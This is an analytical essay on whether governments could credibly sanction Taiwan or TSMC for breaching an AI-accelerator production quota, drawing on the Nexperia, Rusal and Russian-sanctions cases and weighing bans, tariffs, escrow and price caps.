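Some car plants stopped within weeks. According to SemiMedia, Honda suspended production in late October at its plant in Celaya, Mexico, which can build about 200,000 vehicles a year. Honda expected chip shortages to cost it about 150 billion yen in operating profit and 110,000 North American sales in the year to March 2026. It cut its worldwide sales forecast by 280,000 vehicles, but Bloomberg's *Honda Cuts Outlook on Global Chip Shortage, Gloomy EV Demand* (2025) attributes part of the cut to weak demand in Asia. Deutsche Bank analysts forecast a 10% fall in German car production, or 30% in the worst case.

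A trade deal between the United States and China eased the shortage. On November 1 the White House announced that China would allow exports from Nexperia's plants to resume. Washington also suspended for a year a rule that would have extended American export controls to Nexperia because of its owner. Chinese officials began to approve shipments, and Karremans suspended his order on November 19, 50 days after issuing it. He called China's steps a show of goodwill, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025).

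This was only a partial retreat. Karremans gave up his power to block decisions, but Nexperia still had to tell him if it moved equipment or know-how between its sites. Zhang also remained suspended, because the court's measures did not depend on Karremans's order. Karremans told parliament that the court's measures made him more confident about suspending the order.

A government can make a sanction more credible by leaving the decision to a body that the sanction doesn't hurt, and the Enterprise Chamber came close to being one. AP reported that in February 2026 the court kept Zhang suspended and ordered a formal investigation of Nexperia. On November 11 it barred Wingtech from obstructing Nexperia's business, with fines of up to €300 million, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). But the court had jurisdiction only because Nexperia is a Dutch company.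 Foreign courts have no comparable power over TSMC's fabs, and Wingtech argues that even this ruling has no legal effect in China.

The legal fight has spread since the order was suspended. Wingtech is suing Nexperia in China for 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and the return of control, and a court there has frozen 2.1 billion yuan of assets, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026) reports that Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three others, which it accuses of setting up a rival supply chain.

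Nexperia has in effect split in two. In late October 2025 it stopped sending wafers directly to its Chinese plant, which it said was refusing to pay for them. The Chinese unit found domestic suppliers, and its chief executive said in August 2026 that it was close to making its chips entirely from local wafers, according to a Chinese state outlet (任 (2026), in *Nexperia China meldet Durchbruch nach niederländischem Lieferstopp*). The unit says it shipped more than 40 billion chips in 11 months. The main Chinese plant used to handle about 70% of Nexperia's shipments, or roughly 70 billion chips every 11 months, so the Chinese business appears to have recovered a little over half of that volume.

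The rest of Nexperia is adding packaging capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and through outside manufacturers. Its revenue rose 9.3% in the third quarter of 2026, to $389 million, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia grows revenue for another quarter without its Chinese units* (2026).

In his November 2025 letter to parliament, Karremans argued that mutual dependence between European wafer plants and Asian packaging plants made supply more secure. Each side has since spent about a year making itself less dependent on the other. A chip cut-off would give Taiwan and its customers the same incentive to reduce their dependence on each other.

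The case also shows that a government can cause a shortage with a measure that does not restrict trade. A fine on TSMC's foreign subsidiaries, for example, would not itself interrupt supply, but Taiwan could respond by restricting exports, which would cause the shortage that the sanctioning governments had designed the fine to avoid.

### Taiwan and South Africa, 2025

On September 23, 2025, Taiwan's economics ministry announced that companies would need approval to export 47 semiconductor products to South Africa, which was trying to downgrade Taiwan's representative office and make it move from Pretoria to Johannesburg. Bloomberg's *Taiwan Curbs Chip Exports to South Africa in Rare Power Move* (2025) described this as the first time Taiwan had used its chip industry as a weapon against a country closely allied with China.

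Two days later the ministry suspended the plan. The controls never took effect, because they were not due to start until late November, according to Crest Africa's *Taiwan Halts Planned Semiconductor Export Restrictions on South Africa*.

BusinessTech's *Taiwan hits pause on South African restrictions* (2025) reports that Taiwan's foreign ministry linked the decision to a South African request for negotiations. By that account, the threat worked before Taiwan had withheld any chips, though South Africa had agreed only to talk and had not promised to leave the office where it was. The article also treats the reversal as a sign that Taiwan is uncomfortable using chips in diplomatic disputes.

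South Africa is a very small market for Taiwan's chipmakers, so lost sales there can hardly explain the reversal. Taiwan may have worried more that its larger customers might look for other suppliers if they thought it would restrict exports over a diplomatic quarrel. If so, the threat had a cost to Taiwan that doesn't appear in figures for its trade with South Africa.

Taiwan has not ruled out trying chip export controls again. In November 2025 its foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, said they were among the options under assessment, according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Says It Is Assessing the Future Use of Chip Export Curbs* (2025). Using them against the United States would be much riskier, because Taiwan relies on it for customers and military support. But the sanctioning governments could not assume that Taiwan wouldn't retaliate if they penalized it for breaching a quota.

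### How far the senders retreated

| Case | Supplier's share | Damage to buyers | How the sender eased its measure | What the sender obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rusal | About 7% of world aluminium output | London price up by about 30% | Postponed after 17 days, lifted after nearly 10 months | Deripaska gave up majority control |
| Russian nuclear fuel | About 44% of world enrichment capacity | Limited, because imports continued | No ban until 2024, waivers until 2028 | No change in Russian policy |
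| Nexperia | About 5% of simple automotive chips, by revenue | Stoppages at car plants | Order suspended after 50 days | Zhang still suspended, by a court |
| Taiwan and South Africa | Not comparable | None | Plan suspended after two days | A request for talks |

The cases support the credibility condition, under which governments impose sanctions only if they expect to gain more than they lose. Governments either planned for the harm to themselves from the start or changed their measures quickly once it became clear. No government in these cases tolerated a long shortage of something it could not replace.

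A supplier's market share was a poor guide to the damage. Nexperia had a small share by revenue, but its absence stopped assembly lines within weeks because carmakers had not approved enough substitutes. Russia's share of uranium enrichment was far larger, but American reactors kept running because the government let them keep buying. TSMC has a larger share than any of these suppliers, and its products are much harder to replace, so a full cut-off would probably put the governments imposing it under more pressure to retreat than any government faced in these cases.

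Governments sometimes eased a sanction without giving up its purpose. The Treasury made relief for Rusal conditional on a change of ownership, and it maintained the threat by extending the deadline for only a limited time. The Dutch minister suspended an order whose main aim a court was already protecting. In a dispute over a quota, senders could suspend a sanction for 60 days while inspectors checked that a fab had cut its output. The host would then have a reason to cooperate, provided it believed the senders would otherwise resume the sanction.

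Much of the harm fell on countries that had not chosen the measures. American sanctions on Rusal hurt European manufacturers, and a Japanese carmaker lost production in Mexico because of a dispute between the Netherlands and China. The Netherlands also depended on a deal between two larger powers to restart chip shipments. A coalition enforcing a quota would face similar complaints from allies and could lose control of the negotiations to its largest member.

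### What sanctions on Russia cost the senders

The wider sanctions on Russia show that governments will sometimes accept a substantial cost for years. In *Do Sanctions Backfire?*, Rios, Barba and Gianmoena (2026) studied 129 countries from 2000 to 2024. They used data from before 2014, when the first sanctions over Ukraine began, to estimate how prices and income in 42 sanctioning countries moved with those in countries that never joined. They then predicted what prices and income in the 42 countries would have been without joining the sanctions.

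Consumer prices rose about 7.5% relative to predicted prices between 2019–2021 and 2022–2024. In the later period they were only about 2% above the prediction, which implies that they had been about 5% below it before the 2022 invasion. Rios and colleagues found no robust loss of GDP per person for the group as a whole.

Countries that had relied more on Russian energy did worse. A one-standard-deviation increase in Russian fossil-fuel imports relative to GDP was associated with prices about 2.2 percentage points higher and annual growth nearly one percentage point lower. These estimates also reflect Russia's own gas cuts and government aid to households and companies, so the sanctions alone did not necessarily cause these differences.

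The coalition kept its sanctions in place despite these losses, so costly sanctions do not always collapse. Its members regarded the war as a grave threat, and voters could see what the sanctions were for. The coalition had also limited the damage by exempting nuclear fuel at first and letting other buyers purchase Russian oil under a price cap. Other energy suppliers, existing stocks and public money helped keep its members' economies running. Money and stocks would help less in a chip cut-off, because no other supplier could make enough leading-edge chips.

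National averages can also hide the losses that matter most politically. Rios and colleagues cite earlier research, including work by McLean and Whang, in which losses concentrated on particular companies or regions lead to lobbying, evasion and demands for exemptions. The aluminium industry's campaign over Rusal fits this pattern. The first losses from a chip cut-off would fall mostly on a few very large technology companies, which have ample means to lobby.

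### Threats that never became sanctions

A list of imposed sanctions leaves out the threats that worked, as the American political scientist Daniel Drezner argued in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003). A target that would rather concede than suffer a sanction has reason to concede before the sanction starts, so governments tend to end up sanctioning the most stubborn targets. In Drezner's data on American disputes, threats that ended without a sanction produced larger concessions than sanctions that went ahead.

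The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) dataset covers 1,412 cases between 1945 and 2005. In 567 of them, or 40%, a government threatened sanctions but never imposed them, according to *How Vulnerable is India's Economy to Foreign Sanctions?* (Veetil, 2026). That number isn't a count of successful threats, because it also includes bluffs and disputes that faded away.

Leaving out threats that were never carried out could greatly change the measured success rate. Suppose that 30% of the 845 imposed sanctions, about 254, achieved their aim. Including the 567 unimposed threats would make the overall success rate 18% if none of them worked and 58% if all of them did.

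Selection probably also biases the record in the other direction, by overstating how willing governments are to act against suppliers they need. A government that expects a sanction to hurt it badly may never threaten it, and an idea that officials drop in a private meeting leaves no case to count. For example, a dataset that starts with public threats could miss the United States' decision not to ban Russian nuclear fuel in 2022.

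Past success rates are a weak guide to a chip cut-off. Most come from disputes in which the sender could withstand the damage from carrying out its threat, whereas a full cut-off of Taiwan's chips would be among the most self-damaging sanctions any government had imposed. If Taiwan believed the threat, it might still comply without the sanction being imposed. There would then be no breach or sanction to observe, and outsiders could not easily tell whether Taiwan had feared the penalty or had been content to keep to its quota.

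## Whether sanctions could target AI accelerators, or chip revenue, alone

A full cut-off would stop the supply of chips for phones, cars and medical equipment, even though a fab quota would limit only accelerators. Senders might reduce their own losses by banning Taiwanese accelerators and continuing to buy other chips. Or they could keep buying accelerators but take some of Taiwan's revenue from them. American law already defines accelerators well enough for a ban, but a ban would cost the senders much more than it cost Taiwan. Senders would also pay most of a tariff themselves. Holding back or capping payments to TSMC looks more promising.

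### How well smart sanctions have worked

A smart sanction targets specific people, firms, goods or revenues and is meant to spare everything else. *Sanctions Sometimes Smart* (Drezner, 2011) traces the idea to the 1990s trade embargo on Iraq. The embargo cut Iraq's GDP roughly in half, and one estimate it cites puts excess deaths among young children at 100,000 to 227,000 by 1998. Saddam Hussein stayed in power. Governments and the UN then turned to asset freezes, travel bans and arms embargoes, hoping to hurt a regime's powerful supporters and spare its population.

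Drezner found some evidence that smart sanctions are more humane, but concluded that they are no better at winning concessions and in many ways worse. Arms embargoes, for example, changed the target's behaviour less than 8% of the time. He suggests that a narrow sanction may work only by turning the elite against the government, whereas a broad one can also work through mass unrest. But smart sanctions interrupt little trade, so senders lose little by keeping them in place indefinitely, which would be an advantage over a full cut-off.

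The most detailed statistics come from the Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of more than 50 scholars and officials. Its database covers all the UN's targeted sanctions from 1991 to 2014, which the Graduate Institute in Geneva counts as 23 country regimes divided into 63 episodes. The consortium judges each episode separately on whether it coerced the target into changing its behaviour, constrained what the target could do, or signalled that the target had broken an international norm. The codebook, published by the Targeted Sanctions Consortium (2019), gives these rules:

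- The outcome gets a score from 1 to 5. For coercion, 1 means no significant change, 3 means significant concessions and 5 means that the target met all the main demands.
- The sanctions' contribution gets a score from 0 to 5. A 0 means they made matters worse, 3 means they reinforced other measures, and 5 means they were the most important factor.
- A sanction is effective if the outcome scores at least 4 and the contribution at least 3. An outcome of 3 with the same contribution is mixed, and anything else is ineffective.

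If a chipmaker returned to its quota only because demand had collapsed, the outcome would score 5 and the sanction's contribution 1, so the sanction would count as ineffective.

*How and when do sanctions work?*, by Biersteker and van Bergeijk, reports that by these rules UN sanctions succeeded in coercing their targets 10% of the time and in constraining or signalling 27% of the time, with an overall success rate of less than one in four. An earlier, preliminary analysis in *Designing UN Targeted Sanctions* put the overall rate at 31%. The consortium found commodity sanctions highly effective and arms embargoes ineffective on their own, according to the Brown Daily Herald's *Watson panel evaluates U.N. sanctions* (2013).

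Taiwan would be an unusual target for sanctions. Most UN sanctions concerned armed conflicts, terrorism or weapons programmes, often in countries with authoritarian governments. In the studies that Drezner reviews, sanctions work better against democracies and over issues that matter little to the target. He remarks that advice to threaten allied democracies over small matters is of no use to officials dealing with Iran or North Korea, but it would largely apply to a dispute with Taiwan over a slight excess of accelerators. The same studies suggest that broad sanctions win concessions from democracies more quickly than narrow ones.

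Biersteker and van Bergeijk found that sanctions succeeded almost half the time when trade between sender and target exceeded 10% of the target's GDP, compared with a third of the time overall. American trade with Taiwan is well above that level. They also recommend narrow demands, and a demand to cut production by a stated number of wafers would be very narrow.

Taiwan's government might try to protect TSMC from a smart sanction. According to *The sword and the shield*, Russian companies that came under American and European smart sanctions from 2014 lost revenue, assets and employees compared with similar companies. Strategically important companies did better than other sanctioned ones, which suggests the Russian government shielded them at its own expense. If Taiwan did the same for TSMC, perhaps through tax cuts, part of the penalty would fall on the government that had tolerated the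 breach.

### Defining an accelerator in law

US export rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

*TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length*

The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. A chip that does 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that does 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest TPP counts.

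Under the rules revised in October 2023, the strictest controls apply to chips with a TPP of at least 4,800. They also apply to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density, which is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. The density test stops designers from avoiding the main limit by splitting one large chip into several small ones.

Performance limits can cover chips made for other purposes, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers with a total processing performance (TPP) of about 5,300. Companies can also design chips to stay under the limits. Nvidia built the H20 for Chinese customers with a TPP of about 2,400, but gave it more memory bandwidth than its much more powerful H100. This made the H20 good at running trained AI models, and in April 2025 the US government began to require licences for it as well.

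A foundry may not know what a customer's chip will do, so the Commerce Department wrote a different test in January 2025. The department presumes that any logic chip made on a 16/14 nm or finer process is a controlled accelerator. One way to rebut this presumption is to show that the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The foundry estimates the count by multiplying the area of the dies by the process's transistor density. At 140 million transistors per square millimetre, the limit is about 214 square millimetres of silicon. For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

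This test would suit a fab quota, because inspectors could apply it at the factory without running the chip. However, the rule lifts the presumption for chips from approved designers, including the large American companies whose accelerators a quota would have to count. A quota would therefore have to drop that exemption, and the test would then catch some processors for ordinary computers, such as Apple's M3 Max, a laptop chip with 92 billion transistors. A quota could avoid most such mistakes by also limiting the count to chips packaged with HBM, which nearly all leading accelerators have and very few other products do.

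The 2026 US chip tariff is much narrower. Since January 15, importers have had to pay 25% on certain chips and on products that contain them. The tariff covers only chips within one of two bands of performance and memory bandwidth, according to the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* notes that the bands are based on US export rules.

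| Rule | What it measures | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Export rules, 2023 | TPP and performance density | TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 with a density of 5.92 |
| Foundry presumption, 2025 | Process and estimated transistors | 16/14 nm or finer, with 30 billion transistors or more |
| Chip tariff, lower band | TPP and memory bandwidth | TPP of 14,000–17,500 with 4,500–5,000 GB/s |
| Chip tariff, upper band | TPP and memory bandwidth | TPP of 20,800–21,100 with 5,800–6,200 GB/s |

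The bands cover Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, which are both named in Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Proclamation invoking Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act*. They exclude the newer B300, whose memory bandwidth of about 8,000 GB/s is above both bands. A quota would need a minimum threshold instead, because designers could otherwise escape it by making faster chips.

The tariff also exempts chips intended for US data centres, repairs, research, startups, consumer electronics, civilian industry or the public sector. The proclamation defines a data centre as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load for AI. The commerce secretary can exempt other uses.

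As a result, the tariff mostly spares American users. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, reports that $143.2 billion of processing units entered the United States in the first half of 2026 with hardly any tariff paid. He attributes this to the data-centre exemption, but the narrow bands must also have spared many of the newest machines. The tariff does apply to H200s sold to China. Shalev (2026), in *Trump Holds Taiwan's Arms, Taxes Its Chips*, cites a New York Times report that these chips travel from Taiwan to China through the United States so that the US government can collect the 25% tariff.

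The data-centre exemption may not last. The proclamation required the commerce secretary to report on the market for data-centre chips by July 1, 2026, so that the president could decide whether to change the tariff. Stan's *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (2026) says the report had not appeared by late August. In October, *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), by the American technology industry association CCIA, described the exemption as still under review.

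The administration is also working on a broader chip tariff. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in September that companies producing in the United States would be exempt and that those not building there should expect to pay, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). Agreements described in JD Supra's *Presidential Action on Semiconductors and Critical Minerals Under Section 232* may give Taiwan, South Korea and Japan better terms in return for investment in the United States. Separate new US tariffs aimed at foreign overproduction exclude chips and IT equipment, as 안 (2026), in *[美 과잉생산 관세]반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져…부담은 비(非)232조 품목으로*, reported in late November.

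Rules that depend on the user are harder to enforce than rules about the chip itself. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI had matched only 15% of the chips to specific facilities, though it looked only for large ones. Even so, American export policy increasingly depends on location and customer. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes a rule that restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries.

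### Separating accelerators from other chips in production

TSMC makes accelerators, phone chips and computer processors on the same production lines. If sanctioning countries withheld lithography parts or chemicals from a fab, its output of all these products would fall. But TSMC could comply with a ban on accelerators alone and keep making the other chips on those lines, because it prints each wafer with masks made for a particular chip and knows which customer ordered it.

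Advanced packaging is easier to target than wafer production. TSMC uses most of its CoWoS capacity for accelerators, although some networking chips and other specialized processors need it too. Sanctions that stopped the servicing of CoWoS equipment would therefore do little harm to the supply of phones and cars. But some of the same kinds of machine are also used in other packaging, so suppliers would have to know where each machine was.

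The senders could also block shipments of HBM to Taiwan. TSMC could still make nearly everything except accelerators, and Taiwan's government would not have to cooperate. The United States set a legal precedent in December 2024 when it put export controls on HBM, which it defined by memory bandwidth per square millimetre. Most HBM comes from outside Taiwan, though Micron makes some of its HBM there.

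South Korea would have to join such a ban, which could cost its companies more than it would cost TSMC. At the third-quarter rate that Bernstein estimated, SK hynix and Samsung sell about $65 billion of HBM a year, about three times TSMC's 2025 revenue from accelerators. The Korean companies could convert some production lines to ordinary memory, which is also scarce, but they would lose the market where they have the fewest competitors.

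### What a ban would take from TSMC

High-performance computing provided 58% of TSMC's revenue in 2025, and smartphones provided 29%. The high-performance computing figure overstates accelerator sales because it includes processors for personal computers and ordinary servers. TSMC put accelerators at a "high-teens" percentage of its revenue. If the share was 18%, they brought in about $22 billion of the company's $122 billion.

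A worldwide ban on Taiwanese accelerators would at first threaten all $22 billion. TSMC could recover some of it by selling the freed wafers for other chips:

*lost revenue = accelerator revenue − (wafer revenue × share resold × new price ÷ old price)*

TSMC does not disclose how much of its accelerator revenue comes from wafers. The table is based on the assumption that wafers account for three-quarters of it, or $16.5 billion, and that the rest comes from packaging that TSMC could not sell to anyone else.

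| Share of wafers resold | Price compared with before | Revenue recovered | Revenue lost | Loss as share of total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $0 | $22 billion | 18% |
| 50% | 80% | $6.6 billion | $15.4 billion | 13% |
| 80% | 90% | $11.9 billion | $10.1 billion | 8% |
| 100% | 100% | $16.5 billion | $5.5 billion | 5% |

TSMC looks able to sell most of the wafers in the present market. In June 2026 its chairman, C.C. Wei, said customers wanted more than the company could supply, according to Wang. But much of that demand was for AI, and Wei expected a memory shortage to make computer manufacturers use less memory and lower their specifications, so they might not want many more processors. A ban would ease this shortage if memory makers switched from HBM to ordinary memory. TSMC would still need several months to fill its lines with other products.

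The amounts are probably larger now, because TSMC's accelerator sales have been growing faster than the rest of its business. If accelerators provided a quarter of $160 billion in annual revenue, a ban would threaten $40 billion. Taiwan would also lose income from assembling AI servers, but far less than the value of its server exports, because much of a server's price goes to American chip designers and Korean memory makers.

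### What a ban would take from the senders

An accelerator ban would spare the sanctioning countries' carmakers and phone companies but deprive their data-centre operators of the product they most want. It would also hurt their chip designers. Nvidia's data-centre sales, which include networking equipment, came to about $194 billion in the year to January 2026, almost nine times TSMC's 2025 revenue from making accelerators for all its customers. Measured by sales, a ban would therefore do far more damage to Nvidia, an American company, than to TSMC.

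Supporters of a quota would probably still want the accelerators it allowed, although they could reasonably reply that they had already agreed to have fewer. Al Ramiah and colleagues want to stop training runs above a set size, which would leave other uses for accelerators. Governments would also have chosen the size of the quota, and one that wanted four million accelerators a year instead of three million presumably had a use for the fourth million. Only a government that had wanted a lower limit and compromised might welcome losing a few more.

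Accelerators would also be worth more on average under a quota, because buyers would give up their least valuable projects first. Suppose the first accelerators sold in a year are worth $100,000 each to the senders, net of their price, and this value falls by $10,000 with each additional million sold. The senders buy six million without a quota and four million with one.

| | No quota | Quota |
|---|---|---|
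| Accelerators bought in a year | 6 million | 4 million |
| Value of the last one bought | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| Average value | $70,000 | $80,000 |
| Loss if the senders get one million fewer | $45 billion | $65 billion |
| Loss if the senders get none | $420 billion | $320 billion |

In this example the quota cuts the number of accelerators by a third but makes a complete ban only about a quarter cheaper, and it makes a small reduction more expensive. Supporters of a quota are right that they would have less to lose from a complete ban, but $320 billion is still a lot to lose in order to cost TSMC between $5 billion and $40 billion. An accelerator ban is much less favourable to the senders than the earlier example of a partial sanction, which cost the host 40 and the senders 30.

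The senders could instead refuse only the accelerators a fab made beyond its quota. They would lose nothing compared with full compliance, because they had never planned to have those chips. To identify the excess accelerators, inspectors would need a tracking system like the one Koopmanschap and Barten describe, which follows each accelerator from the fab to a monitored data centre.

This penalty is credible but weak. Suppose a batch of extra accelerators costs $6.7 billion to make and sells for $16.7 billion, a profit of $10 billion. If inspectors have an even chance of finding the batch, the chipmaker can expect to gain 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6.7, or about $1.7 billion, so it would still have a small incentive to cheat. It might also find buyers in countries outside the agreement or install the chips in Taiwan.

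### Why buyers would pay most of a tariff

Penalties on revenue avoid these shortages if the chips are still shipped. Drezner (2015) argues in *Targeted sanctions in a world of global finance* that financial sanctions can cost a target about as much as broader ones while doing less harm to others. A tariff, the most familiar penalty of this kind, takes money from the seller only if the seller has to lower its price.

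Suppose TSMC charges $18,500 for a wafer that is worth $30,000 to its customer. A 25% tariff adds $4,625 and brings the total to $23,125. The customer still wants the wafer, so TSMC can keep its price and the customer pays the whole tariff. TSMC would have to offer a discount only if the tariff exceeded about 62%, which would raise the total above $30,000.

The result changes if a rival in a country without the tariff offers an equally good wafer for $19,000. To match that price, TSMC has to cut its own to $15,200, on which the tariff is $3,800. TSMC then receives $3,300 less per wafer than before the tariff, while its customer pays only $500 more. TSMC has no such rival for most accelerators, so it could pass nearly all of a moderate tariff on to its customers.

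Actual tariffs have had similar effects. Mary Amiti, Stephen Redding and David Weinstein found that American buyers bore almost the full cost of the tariffs the United States imposed in 2018. They later found that foreign steelmakers had cut their prices enough to absorb about half of the steel tariff. This fits the example, since steel has many competing suppliers.

A tariff on finished accelerators would be especially poorly targeted, because most of it would fall on value added by Nvidia and others. A 25% tariff on a $40,000 accelerator would be $10,000, but if a wafer yields 50 usable dies, the two dies in a B300 cost Nvidia only about $740, plus packaging. Customs officers would also have to check shipments from outside Taiwan, because many AI servers reach the United States from Mexico.

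CCIA estimates that a 25% tariff on chips and servers would raise the cost of building an American data centre by 15.6%. This implies that chips and servers account for about 62% of the cost and that their sellers would absorb none of the tariff. CCIA puts the investment at risk between 2027 and 2031 at about $900 billion, or $180 billion a year. CCIA represents technology companies that oppose the tariff, and the investment at risk might not all be lost. But its assumption that buyers would pay the whole tariff is sound.

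Tariffs could still pressure TSMC over several years by giving customers a reason to buy from Intel, Samsung or TSMC's own plants in Arizona. Lutnick's plan to spare companies that produce in the United States is meant to do this. The senders could also threaten to withdraw such an exemption from TSMC if Taiwan broke its quota. If they did so, American buyers would pay more until they found another supplier, so the threat would become more credible as those buyers came to depend less on Taiwan.

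### Holding payments in escrow

The senders could let TSMC's customers receive their chips but require them to pay part of the price into a blocked account. TSMC would get the money when inspectors confirmed that production was back within the quota. Unlike a tariff, this would not raise the price customers paid.

The United States did something similar with Iranian oil. From 2013, its sanctions pushed countries that still bought the oil to hold their payments in local accounts, where Iran could spend the money mainly on goods from the buying country. About $6 billion that had built up in South Korea became part of an American prisoner exchange with Iran in 2023. The money was still useful as a bargaining tool years after South Korea had received the oil.

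Holding back a quarter of North American customers' payments to TSMC in 2025 would have blocked about $23 billion. But if TSMC were sure of getting the money a year later, it would lose only the return it could have earned in the meantime, about $1.6 billion at 7%. The penalty would be much larger if the sanctioning governments could confiscate the money after a deadline.

Blocking too much money would eventually reduce the senders' own supply. TSMC spent about $41 billion on plants and equipment in 2025, and it might delay new fabs if it ran short of cash. An escrow account would also need careful supervision. The UN held Iraq's oil revenue in escrow in the 1990s under its Oil for Food programme, which Drezner cites as an example of how sanctions can encourage corruption.

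### A price cap

A price cap takes revenue from the seller and gives it to the buyer. On December 5, 2022, the G7 countries, the European Union and Australia barred their companies from shipping, insuring or financing Russian crude oil sold for more than $60 a barrel. They wanted Russia to keep exporting, because a sudden loss of its oil would have raised prices for everyone. Russia depended heavily on Western tankers and insurance at the time, so the coalition could influence even sales to countries outside it.

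Russia's budget revenue from oil and gas fell by 24% in 2023, while its oil exports held up. The price cap caused only part of the drop in revenue, since world oil prices also fell and the EU stopped buying most seaborne Russian crude on the day the cap began. The cap's effect faded as Russia assembled a fleet of old tankers that operated without Western insurance. By late 2023, Russia was selling most of its crude above the $60-a-barrel cap.

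For chips, the senders could forbid their companies to pay TSMC more than a set price for accelerator wafers. ASML and the American makers of design software could take the role of the insurers by serving TSMC only if it respected the cap. A cap of $14,000 on an $18,500 wafer would cut TSMC's revenue from these wafers by 24%, or about $4 billion a year on the earlier assumption of $16.5 billion in wafer sales. TSMC's gross margin in 2025 was about 60%, so a wafer sold at $14,000 would probably still be profitable.

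TSMC would find it harder to replace its customers than Russia did, because a handful of American companies design most leading accelerators. But it could easily avoid a price cap on accelerators alone by using the same production lines to make phone chips and selling those at full price. The sanctioning countries would then get fewer accelerators. They could prevent this by capping the price of every leading-edge wafer, but that would turn a narrow penalty into a dispute over most of TSMC's business.

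Buyers might also undermine the cap. During a shortage, each would be tempted to offer TSMC extra money for a larger share of its output, perhaps disguised as a packaging fee or an advance payment. But auditors would have only a few large companies to check, which is easier than tracking hundreds of tankers.

Unusually, the senders would profit from a cap. This makes their threat to impose one easy to believe, but it also gives them a reason to contrive a breach, as with Williamson's forfeited bonds, unless the savings go into a fund that none of them controls.

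### How large the penalty would have to be

A revenue penalty could be small and still deter a breach motivated by profit. Suppose TSMC exceeded its quota by a tenth of its 2025 accelerator sales, or $2.2 billion. At a 60% margin, it would earn about $1.3 billion from the breach. If inspectors had a 50% chance of detecting the breach and the senders were certain to penalize it once detected, any penalty above $2.6 billion would make cheating unprofitable on average. The price cap in the example would exceed that threshold, taking $4 billion.

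The required penalty would be higher if the quota had made accelerators scarce and raised their price. If the price had doubled, the extra chips would earn TSMC about $3.5 billion, and the penalty would have to exceed $7 billion. A price cap would also take more from TSMC then, because it would force a larger price cut. But no penalty of this size would stop a government that wanted the accelerators for its own AI programme and cared little about the revenue.

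Taiwan could respond to a revenue penalty by restricting exports, as China did over Nexperia. But Taiwan would then be starting the cut-off itself, and TSMC would be giving up about $90 billion a year in North American sales to escape a penalty of a few billion. Retaliating quietly, by delivering late or giving other customers priority, would cost TSMC much less and be harder for the sanctioning countries to prove.

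## What concentrated production means for enforcing a fab quota

Very few fabs can make leading AI accelerators, so inspectors would have a good chance of noticing if one exceeded its quota. The same scarcity creates the mutual hostage problem, which protects the fabs' host country from sanctions. Spreading production more widely would make Taiwan easier to sanction, but it would also give inspectors more sites to watch and could give another country the protection Taiwan has now.

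### Catching a breach and punishing it

Barnett wants governments to keep the chip supply chain concentrated, because fewer sources of new chips are easier to track. He recommends export controls on chipmaking machines. At a minimum, he says, governments should let these machines spread only to countries that are likely to accept inspections later. He expects governments would struggle to regain the ability to track new production once they lost it.

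Koopmanschap and Barten add that nobody can currently build a secret fab for frontier accelerators, because it would be too large and complex to hide. If monitoring failed, governments could halt production altogether by closing a handful of plants. This conclusion covers technical feasibility but leaves out the legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles, where the mutual hostage problem arises.

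Concentrated production mainly helps detect secret breaches. If Taiwan's government openly let TSMC exceed its quota, customers and trade statistics would soon reveal the extra chips wherever the fabs were. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that their methods for detecting covert violations would not prevent overt ones. Their draft treaty, which Barnett co-wrote, closely resembles the one on the *If Anyone Builds It* website.

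Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, see concentrated chip production as a weakness. They want countries to subsidize advanced fabs on their own territory to secure their chip supply and improve their bargaining power. Their main concern is a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which they say many analysts think has at least a 10% chance of happening within a decade. They do not propose a fab quota, but a country with its own fabs would also lose less by sanctioning Taiwan.

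The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. Barnett's minimum condition would allow new fabs in the United States if the US government was likely to accept inspections. TSMC plans only 12 fabrication and packaging plants in Arizona, and it would keep the records in both Arizona and Taiwan. Inspectors could probably handle that, but they would have much more trouble if a dozen governments each built up a national chipmaker with its own suppliers.

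### Moving production to the United States

The earlier worked example can show how dispersing production would affect the two conditions. The host still gains 10 by cheating, and compliance is still worth 400 to the senders. The other figures are again illustrative and assume that the United States has enough fabs to meet most of its own needs, which would take far more than the 30% of TSMC's most advanced capacity now planned for Arizona.

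| | Concentrated, Taiwan cheats | Dispersed, Taiwan cheats | Dispersed, United States cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of detection | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Host's loss from a full cut-off | 200 | 120 | 200 |
| Sender cost | 300 | 100 | 500 |
| Chance of restoring compliance | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Expected benefit to the senders | 120 | 120 | 40 |
| Would the senders gain by acting? | No | Yes | No |
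| Host's expected penalty if they were certain to act | 100 | 48 | 80 |

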